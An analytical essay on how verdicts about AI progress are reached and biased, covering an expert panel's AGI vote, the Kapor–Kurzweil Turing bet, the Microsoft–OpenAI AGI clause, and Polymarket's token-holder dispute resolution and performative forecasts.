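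Respondents very probably saw the definition in the main text, because it has the exact thresholds of a resolution criterion and comes directly after the institute's description of the question. The footnote is attached to a passing mention of "AGI timelines" in the introduction and looks like a loose paraphrase. The two definitions differ enough to change the date. Outperforming the best person in a field is harder than outperforming someone in the top tenth, although removing the cost limit makes the test easier. The footnote also uses the date of the system itself rather than the date the panel agrees.

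The summary also leaves open who counts as a panelist. Members of the public outnumber the experts by about four to one, so if they count, they could decide on their own that AGI exists. The institute almost certainly means only the experts, because its 2025 scenario question lists only expert fields in describing the panel, but respondents in 2026 might not have remembered that.

Finding the year in which a majority first agrees requires repeated votes, and the summary contains no schedule for them. The schedule matters because a single majority settles the question. Suppose 45% of eligible experts think AGI exists, and the institute polls 231 of them at random each year. The chance that more than half say yes is about 6% in any one year, but about 48% over ten years. The risk of such a chance majority would be smaller on a real panel that keeps many of the same members, and the institute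 could reduce it further by requiring a majority in two consecutive years.

### Who will be left to vote

The promised three years of surveys end in 2028, more than two years before the scenario vote, though Murphy and colleagues write elsewhere that the panel will continue for many years. If the panel is unavailable in December 2030, or its composition has changed significantly, the institute will recruit another with the mix of fields given in the question.

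That mix was already out of date when the report appeared:

| Field | Mix given in the question | Experts in the first three surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 40% | 22% |
| Economics | 10% | 20% |
| Industry | 15% | 22% |
| Policy | 35% | 35% |

The first column probably shows who had enrolled when the institute wrote the question. Most readers would call a fall from 40% to 22% significant, so the condition for recruiting a new panel may already hold. The institute would then have to decide whether to replace the people who made the forecasts with a panel that matches the forecasters' instructions.

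The choice of mix could decide a close vote. Suppose the institute used the same rule for the AGI question, and 70% of computer scientists, 30% of economists and 40% of the others thought AGI existed. The vote would be 51% yes with the mix in the question, but 45% with the mix in the first three surveys. The fields may not differ that much, however, since Murphy and colleagues found few significant differences between the fields' forecasts in the first three surveys.

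A replacement panel with the right mix of fields could still hold different views from the original. Karger and colleagues surveyed a separate group of experts between October 2025 and February 2026, and the median economist gave rapid progress a 10% chance. At about the same time, the median economist on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave it 20%. Both groups consisted largely of well-cited academics, but who agreed to take part seems to have made a considerable difference.

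Many of the original members will have left by 2030. Of the 339 experts who took part in the first three surveys, at most 231 answered the one in February and March 2026. Most of the early losses came between the first and second surveys, so the panel may now be fairly stable. If one in ten of the remaining experts leaves each year, about 140 will be left for the scenario vote and fewer than 20 in 2050. The average respondent to the first survey was 37 and would be 77 in 2065. Forecasts of a majority for AGI are therefore mostly predictions about the votes of people the institute has not yet chosen, some of whom have not yet been born.

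### Members who judge their own forecasts

Members who vote in 2030 will help determine the scores of their own forecasts. They have little financial incentive to favor those forecasts, because with 231 voters, one person can move a scenario's share by only 0.4 percentage points, which would barely affect their prize.

A more likely problem is that forecasters keep their original reading of the question. Someone who predicted few votes for "rapid" in 2025, because the description seemed to demand near-perfect AI, will probably apply the same standard in 2030. That would be honest, but it would make the panel's votes less independent of its forecasts than outsiders' votes would be. The institute uses outside experts as a fallback for several questions that depend on statistics, where personal interpretation matters least. It could also put the scenario question to outsiders in December 2030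 and publish both results. If the two groups' votes were split similarly, self-judging would be much less of a concern.

Rewards for voting could create another problem. The institute plans to give voters a reason to be truthful, but Murphy and colleagues had not chosen a method when they wrote the report. They mention reciprocal scoring as a possibility. If a version of it paid panel members for agreeing with each other, they would have a reason to vote for the scenario they expected others to choose. Moderate progress would be an obvious choice because it was well ahead in the published forecast. A flat fee would avoid this and seems good enough for a question that takes a few minutes.

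The plan does not mention a second round or an exchange of reasons. Both might help, since many members are economists or policy researchers who may not know what the best household robots can do. At the current rate, another full survey of 231 experts would cost about $38,500, which is not a serious obstacle.

But the forecasters were predicting the result of one vote. Feedback usually brings a panel's answers closer together, so a second round would probably raise the leading scenario's share and lower the scores of forecasters who had correctly predicted the first-round split. The institute could score the forecasts on the first vote, then share the members' reasons, hold a second vote and publish its result separately. The difference between the two results would show how much of the disagreement came from missing information.

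### Standards that may rise

People may demand more of AI as it improves, so a system that would have amazed the panel in 2025 may seem ordinary in 2030. The institute guards against this by tying many of its criteria to 2025. The scenarios refer to what publishers would release and what professionals earned that year, and the AGI definition uses the performance of professionals in 2025. This should work fairly well for the scenario vote. But by 2050, few voters will clearly remember how well a good lawyer or accountant worked in 2025, and many professionals will have spent their whole careers working with AI.

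The questions about AI's shortcomings have less protection, because what counts as a "serious" limitation depends on how people use AI. Suppose that by 2030 AI systems make up facts a tenth as often as in 2025, but people rely on them for ten times as many important decisions. The number of harmful errors could be the same, and a panel member could reasonably call hallucination as serious a limitation as before. A forecaster who correctly predicted the technical improvement would then do badly on the question.

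The institute could measure any change in standards before the votes take place. Each December it could show members the same written description of an imaginary AI system, listing what it can and can't do, and ask which scenario it matches and whether it is AGI. Any change in the answers would then have to come from the members. If only the newcomers answered differently, the cause would be turnover. If people who had been on the panel since 2025 also changed their answers, the institute would know that their standards had changed, and roughly by how much.

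## Bets, contracts and markets in which the verdict has consequences

Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel will have little money at stake when they vote in 2030. Elsewhere, a verdict can decide who receives a donation, a share of a company's revenue or millions of dollars in bets. Such stakes can bias the judges and change what the people being judged build or announce. A published forecast can also affect the event, even if nobody has bet on it. In each judging arrangement below, either the judges vote without anonymous rounds of feedback or the panel never met, so none is a Delphi.

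### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil $20,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under the terms of *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the money goes to charity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that Kapor co-founded, will receive it if he wins, and the Kurzweil Foundation will receive it if Kurzweil wins.

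The procedure that Kurzweil, in *A wager on the Turing test*, published is much more demanding than a casual chat. A committee appoints three judges and three "human foils", people whom the judges don't know personally or by reputation. Each judge exchanges text messages with the computer and with each foil for two hours, which adds up to 24 hours of interviews per trial. The computer then has to meet two conditions:

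- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- When the judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the foils.

Even a computer that nobody could tell from a person might fail a trial. Suppose each of the three judges knows that one of the four candidates is a computer and picks one at random. The chance that at least two judges pick wrongly is 0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, or 84%, and the computer must also meet the ranking condition.

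The judges have no stake in the bet, but the two bettors or their representatives sit with a third member on the committee that appoints them. This is reasonable because each side can object to a judge who favours the other.

The bet is still open. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman made headlines in 2014 for passing a Turing test. According to Press and Appearances' *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found it lacking, did not claim to have won, and expected a long period of dubious claims. Today's chatbots are far better, but none seems to have taken the full test. In Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 525 forecasters put the chance that one will pass in time at 85%.

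Some of the remaining 15% must reflect the chance that nobody holds a proper trial, in which case Kapor wins by default. AI companies generally train their chatbots to admit to being machines, so somebody would have to prepare a version that pretends to be human. A $20,000 donation is too small to persuade a company to do that, but the publicity might.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

Much more money depended on the AGI clause in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, under which Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces it to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is too vague to settle a commercial dispute. In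 December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had a more concrete test, which required systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit for the early investors.

This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, and Windows Central reported that Microsoft was worried it would. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any such declaration. Six months later the companies amended the agreement again. The table compares the terms they announced.

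| Right or payment | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue share | Until the panel verifies AGI, with payments spread over a longer period | OpenAI pays Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap; Microsoft stops paying OpenAI |
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's exclusive licence, and exclusive sale of access to the models through its Azure cloud service | Until AGI | No longer exclusive |
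| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Limits on the computing Microsoft may use to develop AGI with OpenAI's technology | Until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |

In its announcement, OpenAI did not define AGI or say how the panel's members would be chosen, how many there would be or how they would vote. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* also reported that the companies had not said who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. In a joint statement with Microsoft in February, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the definition and the process were unchanged, without describing either.

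Under the announced terms, the panel could have stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, but it could not have acted if OpenAI made no declaration. Suppose there was a 40% chance that OpenAI would build AGI by 2030, a 70% chance that it would then declare it in time, and an 80% chance that the panel would agree. The chance of a correct verification by 2030 would have been 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 22%. The date of the verdict would have depended on OpenAI's legal strategy as well as its technology, so it could not simply be read as the date of AGI.

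The clause appears to have ended on 27 April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention the panel. Willison concluded that the clause had ended, and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) interpreted the phrase the same way. They are very probably right, because the new terms would have left the panel little to decide.

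The panel seems never to have ruled, so nobody knows whether its members would have been impartial. The case is better evidence that a stake changes what the parties do, since the two companies tied large payments to a judgment about AGI, then replaced that judgment with a date and a cap. OpenAI said it wanted flexibility and certainty. The stake may also have affected what the companies said about AGI, though the evidence is weak. The Decoder noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, while the contract still depended on it, but people with no contract at stake say the same.

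### Token holders who judge their own bets

Prediction markets have produced many more verdicts. On Polymarket, the largest of them, people buy "yes" and "no" shares in an event, and each share on the winning side pays one dollar. Polymarket leaves disputes to UMA, a system run by the holders of a digital token. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes the procedure:

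1. Somebody proposes an answer and posts a bond.
2. If nobody challenges it within a set period, from two hours to two days, the answer stands. People challenge only about 1.5% of proposals.
3. Token holders vote on a challenged answer, with more votes for those who hold more tokens. The vote takes two to four days.
4. Voters whose answer the system counts as incorrect lose some of their tokens. In practice these are the voters in the minority.

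Disputes are rare, but Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) put the trading volume of disputed events on Polymarket at $972 million.

Many of the voters also bet. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports a Wall Street Journal analysis of blockchain records, which found that at least 60% of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. That figure is probably an underestimate, because a voter can bet through an account that nobody has linked to them. The analysis doesn't show how often votes by people with money on the outcome changed a result.

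The best-known error concerned a US–Ukraine mineral deal. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Polymarket market, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to the deal before April 2025. Somebody proposed "yes" when no qualifying agreement existed, and the final outcome was "yes" even though somebody else challenged the proposal. Polymarket refused to refund the losers, saying this was not "a market failure", according to Protos' *Polymarket’s $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today*.

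Such an attack can be very profitable. When everybody can see that an event hasn't happened, "yes" shares may cost three cents. Someone who buys a million of them for $30,000 and then wins the vote for "yes" collects $1 million. The fine doesn't deter a voter who controls the majority, because the honest minority pays it, and it can push honest voters towards the wrong answer if they expect to be outvoted. It isn't clear whether large holders of "yes" shares decided the mineral-deal vote or whether other voters followed the majority they expected.

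A dispute in 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate bias from bad rules. People had bet on Polymarket on whether Strategy, a company with large bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. The Defiant reported that on 1 June the company disclosed selling 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May. The token holders still upheld "no". One trader, who claimed to have lost $500,000, argued that the voters had no choice because Polymarket had changed the rules, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*. If the trader is right, unbiased voters would also have upheld "no".

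The Strategy market also shows how a bet could change the event being bet on. The sale was worth about $2.5 million, while trading in the market exceeded $60 million. Someone able to order such a sale could in principle earn more from the bet than from the bitcoin. There is no sign that anyone at Strategy did this, but AI company staff who can move a model's release by a week face the same temptation.

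In one large market about AI, the criterion seems to have mattered more than the judges. Struct, a trading data site, lists a market with $1 million in volume on whether "any AI" would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. That summer, Google and OpenAI both announced models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). Yet "no" last traded at 99.9 cents.

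The explanation is probably in the rest of the rules, which named two AI competitions, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO prize, as the sources for the result. Neither company had won either one. In the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, one forecaster noted that the price was 70% there and 30% on real-money markets. Another guessed that the real-money markets required an open-source AI. Much of the gap may therefore have come from different rules rather than different views of AI's ability in mathematics.

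### Forecasts that change the event

One of the RAND panellists objected in 1964 that forecasts can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may start a run on it, while a warning about a cyberattack may lead companies to fix the flaw in time.

*Performative prediction*, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues formally defined in 2020, is prediction that influences the outcome it is about. Let D(x) be the distribution of outcomes if somebody publishes the forecast x. The expected penalty for x is its average penalty over outcomes drawn from D(x), so changing the forecast also changes the outcomes used to score it. A forecast x is *stable* if no other forecast would have a lower average penalty over outcomes drawn from D(x). The consistent announcements that Gordon and Helmer described are stable in this sense. A forecast is *optimal* if no other forecast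 has a lower expected penalty when each is scored on the outcomes it would produce.

Stable and optimal forecasts can be quite different. Suppose a company is more likely to build a certain AI system by 2030 if a high forecast attracts investors, and the chance that it succeeds is

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.6x

If forecasters publish 60%, the chance of the event becomes 46%. If they correct the forecast to 46%, the chance falls to about 38%, and repeated corrections bring both the forecast and the chance to 25%. A 25% forecast is stable, and its expected Brier penalty is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. But a forecaster who publishes 0% lowers the chance to 10% and has an expected penalty of only 0.10. The Brier score normally rewards honesty, but here it rewards a forecast the forecaster knows is wrong, because publishing that forecast makes the event easier to predict.

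None of the cases above shows that a published forecast changed an event in AI. The markets come closest, because a price could influence a verdict. "No" was trading at about 89 cents before the vote on the Strategy dispute, so a token holder who wanted to avoid the fine had a reason to follow the price. But voters who read the rules and ignored the price could also have chosen "no".

Someone could test whether publishing forecasts changes what happens by collecting forecasts on, say, 200 similar AI milestones and publishing a random half. If the milestones with published forecasts were reached more or less often than the others, publication would be the likely cause. This might work for benchmark scores or product releases, but it can't work for AGI, because there is only one event and people have already read the forecasts.

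A verdict usually comes too late to change the event it is about, but it can affect the outcomes of other forecasts that are still open. If a respected panel announced that AGI existed, governments might restrict AI, which could change the outcomes of forecasts about its use five years later.

### Keeping interested judges honest

The obvious safeguard is to choose judges who have no stake. "Scout", whom the group UMA.rocks removed over allegations of market manipulation, admitted to regularly voting on markets while holding positions in them, and told the Wall Street Journal that the only alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". But organisers can pay judges directly for their effort instead of relying on a stake to motivate them. Liu and colleagues simulated payments to voters using past Polymarket and UMA data, and found that about $120 or less would be enough for 99% of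 the markets their system accepted, under their baseline assumptions. That is little compared with the sums at stake in most disputes.

Finding disinterested judges would be harder for questions about AGI, since many of the people who know most about the best systems work for the companies that build them or own shares in them. A panel could require members to declare such interests and exclude those whose employer would gain or lose from the verdict. Language models have no bets, but they may not be neutral if their maker is a party to the bet or contract. Wen and colleagues tested whether models with web access can match the quality of UMA's votes. The test is useful, but agreement with those votes is a weak standard when some of the voters had money on the result.

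Fixing the criterion in advance protects each side from a later rewording that favours the other, and Polymarket has not always done so. Reticulating's blog post *Polymarket Isn’t a Prediction Market for the Real World* describes a market on whether a suicide note by Jeffrey Epstein would be released. Polymarket added a rule after the token holders had already determined that the answer was yes. A fixed criterion can still be a poor one, as the olympiad market suggests, but accepting an occasional odd verdict seems better than letting anyone change the rules once they can see who would benefit.

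UMA hides votes until polling ends, which stops people from copying the largest holders, but bettors can still lobby voters. DL News saw chat logs in which a token holder said that prominent bettors frequently asked for votes in their favour. Because UMA reveals the votes afterwards, a bettor who pays for a vote can check how it was cast. Permanent secrecy would prevent that check, but it would also have prevented the Wall Street Journal from finding the conflicts of interest. For a small panel on AI, a sensible compromise would be to publish the members' financial interests and the vote count, but not how each member voted.

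No independent body could overrule the token holders' verdict on the mineral deal. *SoK* (2025), a review of decentralised prediction markets, found that UMA's five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes. It favours larger panels and higher bonds or fees on appeal, so that capturing the vote costs more as a dispute continues. Liu and colleagues would instead let anyone who posts a bond refer a vote to a trusted reviewer, who could take the stakes of those who voted wrongly and use them to compensate the losers. They prove that manipulation is unprofitable in any market their system accepts, but the proof relies on the reviewer being honest. Appeals would probably be rare, since more than half of the challenges they studied arose because someone proposed an answer too early.

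Organisers can also limit how much money one vote can move by making the payment proportional to the vote share. If $1 billion depends on the majority of an 11-member panel split six to five, changing one vote moves the whole sum. With proportional payment, it moves about $91 million. That reduces the reward for bribing a single judge, although every vote then affects the payment, even when the panel isn't close to a tie. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have designed mechanisms with such fractional outcomes, but that current prediction markets pay all or nothing.

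Delayed publication is the only one of these safeguards that deals directly with self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts. Forecasters could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their answers now and the answers after the deadline, which would prove that they hadn't changed them. There seems to be no evidence yet on how well this works for AI forecasts. Delaying publication makes a forecast useless as a warning, so it suits a test of forecasters' skill much better than a question about a disaster that people could still prevent.
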